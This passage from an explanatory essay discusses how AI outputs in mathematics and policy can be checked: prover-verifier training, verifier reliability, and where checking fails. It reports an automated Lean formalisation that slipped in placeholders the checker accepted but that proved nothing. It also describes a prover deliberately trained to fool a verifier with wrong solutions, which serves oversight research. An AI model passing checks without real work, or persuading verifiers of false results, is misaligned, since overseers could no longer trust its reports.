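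### Training a model to write solutions that others can check

Developers can also train a model to make checking easier. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems with known answers. The training has several steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
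2. A much stronger model, the prover, learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. In a second role, the prover learns to write wrong solutions that the verifier also accepts.
4. The verifier trains on both kinds of solution, and the cycle starts again.

The wrong solutions keep the prover from winning by persuasion alone. If confident language fools the verifier, the prover will use it in wrong solutions too, and the verifier will learn to ignore it.

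Over several rounds the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time to judge each solution also checked the helpful prover's work more accurately, although nobody had trained the prover on human judgements. When the researchers instead rewarded the model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them.

The model trained to write readable solutions that satisfied the verifier gained about half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone. For example, if training for correctness alone raised a model's accuracy from 60% to 80%, training it to satisfy the verifier would raise it from 60% to about 70%.

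*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this tradeoff by dividing the work between two models. One trains only to find correct solutions, and the other learns to rewrite them in a form that a weaker model can check. The nine mathematicians did something similar for the Erdős problem. But rewriting raises the same question of faithfulness, since the rewritten solution may differ from the original.

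In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek applied a related method to whole proofs in ordinary mathematical language, for which a correct final answer is not enough. A verifier model grades each proof and lists its faults. Because the verifier can invent faults, another check tests whether they are real. With a lot of computing time, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the problems of the 2024 Putnam competition for university students.

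All of this training needs a reliable source of grades. Kirchner's team had an answer key, and DeepSeek started from proofs that experts had marked. Research mathematics is harder to grade. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten unpublished research problems in February 2026, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

### Whether reliability is enough

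Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that people can be justified in believing a computer's result without understanding how the computer reached it. They write about scientific simulations, which often involve too many steps for anyone to follow. In their view, the belief is justified when the process is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. Their four kinds of evidence for reliability are tests of the program against mathematics and measurements, agreement between different models, a history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts.

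This fits the Riemann hypothesis well, because the people who certified the proof did not understand it but had excellent evidence that their checkers were reliable. It also fits ordinary medicine. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* notes that millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin over 70 years, although nobody fully understands how it works.

The essay nevertheless argues that science needs more than reliability. It warns that AI systems may express discoveries in concepts that don't match human ones, and that discoveries people can't interpret will be useless because nobody can turn them into treatments or policies. It points out that metformin, an apparent counterexample, came out of a long chain of human experiments. Doctors also know what the drug is, what dose to give and which patients should avoid it, and they need to know these things whether or not anyone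 knows the mechanism. People would need to understand a machine's discovery at least that well.

Park raises a different objection, that understanding, unlike a finished proof, is a capacity people keep only by training new mathematicians, and the United States is cutting the money for that training. Checking formal proofs also depends on this capacity, because it takes someone who knows the subject to notice what has been left unproved. When one team had an automated system formalise the disproof of Erdős's conjecture in Lean, the library lacked the number theory it needed, so the system filled the gap with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing. Another team finished a formal proof only by assuming two deep theorems.

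Durán and Formanek could accept this, because expert judgement is one of their four kinds of evidence. Park also favours machine checking, and proposes that AI systems state the claims behind important decisions in a form that independent programs can check. So the two sides disagree less about whether checking can justify belief than about whether people could still do it well once they no longer understood the subject.

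A process can be reliable for one set of cases and not for another, which weakens the appeal to reliability. Suppose a network reads 95% of chest X-rays correctly. Its accuracy might be about 98% on nine-tenths of the X-rays and only 70% on the rest, which come from portable machines at patients' bedsides. The 95% figure is misleading for a patient in bed. Doctors can correct for this if they know that the type of machine matters, but if they don't know what the network responds to, they may not know which groups of patients to test separately.

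### Where checking fails

A government might ask an AI system which banking rules would best prevent a financial crisis over the next 20 years. No proof can settle this, because the answer depends on how people and markets behave. A proof could show that a conclusion follows from the system's assumptions, but as Park concedes, a valid proof can start from false premises or answer a badly chosen question.

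Nobody can test the answer in time either. The government would have to wait 20 years, and even then it would see only what happened under the rules it chose. A country without a crisis might have had good rules or good luck. The government can't run a quick experiment, because it has no second copy of the economy on which to try other rules.

A long track record would help. If a system has answered *n* independent questions of one kind without a mistake, the highest error rate reasonably consistent with this record is about 3/*n*, found by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate *p*. After 300 correct answers, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. For banking rules judged by their effects over 20 years, nobody will ever have 300 independent outcomes to check.

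People could instead check parts of the system's advice, such as its arithmetic, its sources and its forecasts of next month's interest rates. Good results would be some evidence in its favour. But a system might forecast next month's rates well simply because rates seldom change much in a month, and that would be no help over 20 years. To know whether its short-term record bears on its long-term advice, people would have to know something about how it produces both the forecasts and the advice.
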